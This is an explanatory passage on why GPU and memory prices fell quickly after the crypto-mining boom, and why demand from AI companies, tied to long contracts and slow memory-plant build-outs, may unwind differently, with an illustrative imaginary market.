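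Digital Trends reported that graphics cards in Germany sold for up to 304% of list price in May 2021, at the peak of the mining boom. Memory prices have risen even more since 2025, but memory is only one part of a phone or laptop, so the prices of those products have risen far less.

### Why mining demand ended faster

Miners had no customers to serve and no obligation to keep buying cards, so when the price of ether fell, any of them could cancel the next purchase. Because they all depended on the same coin, they tended to stop buying at the same time.

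AI companies cannot leave the market as quickly as miners, because they have long leases and memory contracts. In the earlier imaginary market, 100 people want a card at $500 and 40 extra buyers push the price to $700. If the 40 are miners and the coin crashes, they all leave and the price returns to $500. If they are AI companies and 30 have two-year contracts, only ten can leave right away, and the price falls to $650.

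Mining booms also limited themselves, because miners shared a fixed pot of rewards and every new card reduced the income of the others. In AI, a new data centre can take customers from existing ones, but total revenue can also grow as cheaper or better AI attracts new users and new uses.

Contracts do not keep prices high indefinitely. Many companies had reserved H100s for years, but they later rented out those they did not need, and rents fell by 75%. The contracts had guaranteed Nvidia's sales whether or not anyone had a use for the chips. An AI slump could similarly leave buyers with memory or computing they would have to resell cheaply.

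The time needed to add capacity matters as much as the contracts. TSMC could double its packaging capacity in about a year, so the H100 shortage ended almost as quickly as the mining shortage, even though AI demand kept growing. But new memory plants take three years or more. Contracts may also make the fall in memory prices steeper, because they encourage companies to build plants that open just as the agreements expire. If 30 contract buyers left the imaginary market after factories had expanded from 100 cards a month to 120, the price would fall to $400, below where it started.
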